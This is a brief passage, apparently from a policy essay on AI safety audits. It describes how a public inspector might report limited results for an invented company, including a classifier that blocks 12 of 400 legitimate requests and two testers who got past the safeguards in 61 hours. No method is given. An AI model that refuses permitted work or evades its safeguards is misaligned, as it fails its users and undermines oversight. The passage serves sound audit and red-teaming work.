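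A public inspector could likewise publish a limited statement instead of a pass. For the invented company, the inspector might report that the criteria matched the public standard in 57 of 60 categories, and that one product had an outdated classifier until the inspectors found it. The inspector might also report that the corrected system blocked all 300 dangerous requests and 12 of 400 legitimate ones. The statement should include that two skilled testers got past the safeguards in 61 hours, and that all these results apply only to the versions tested.
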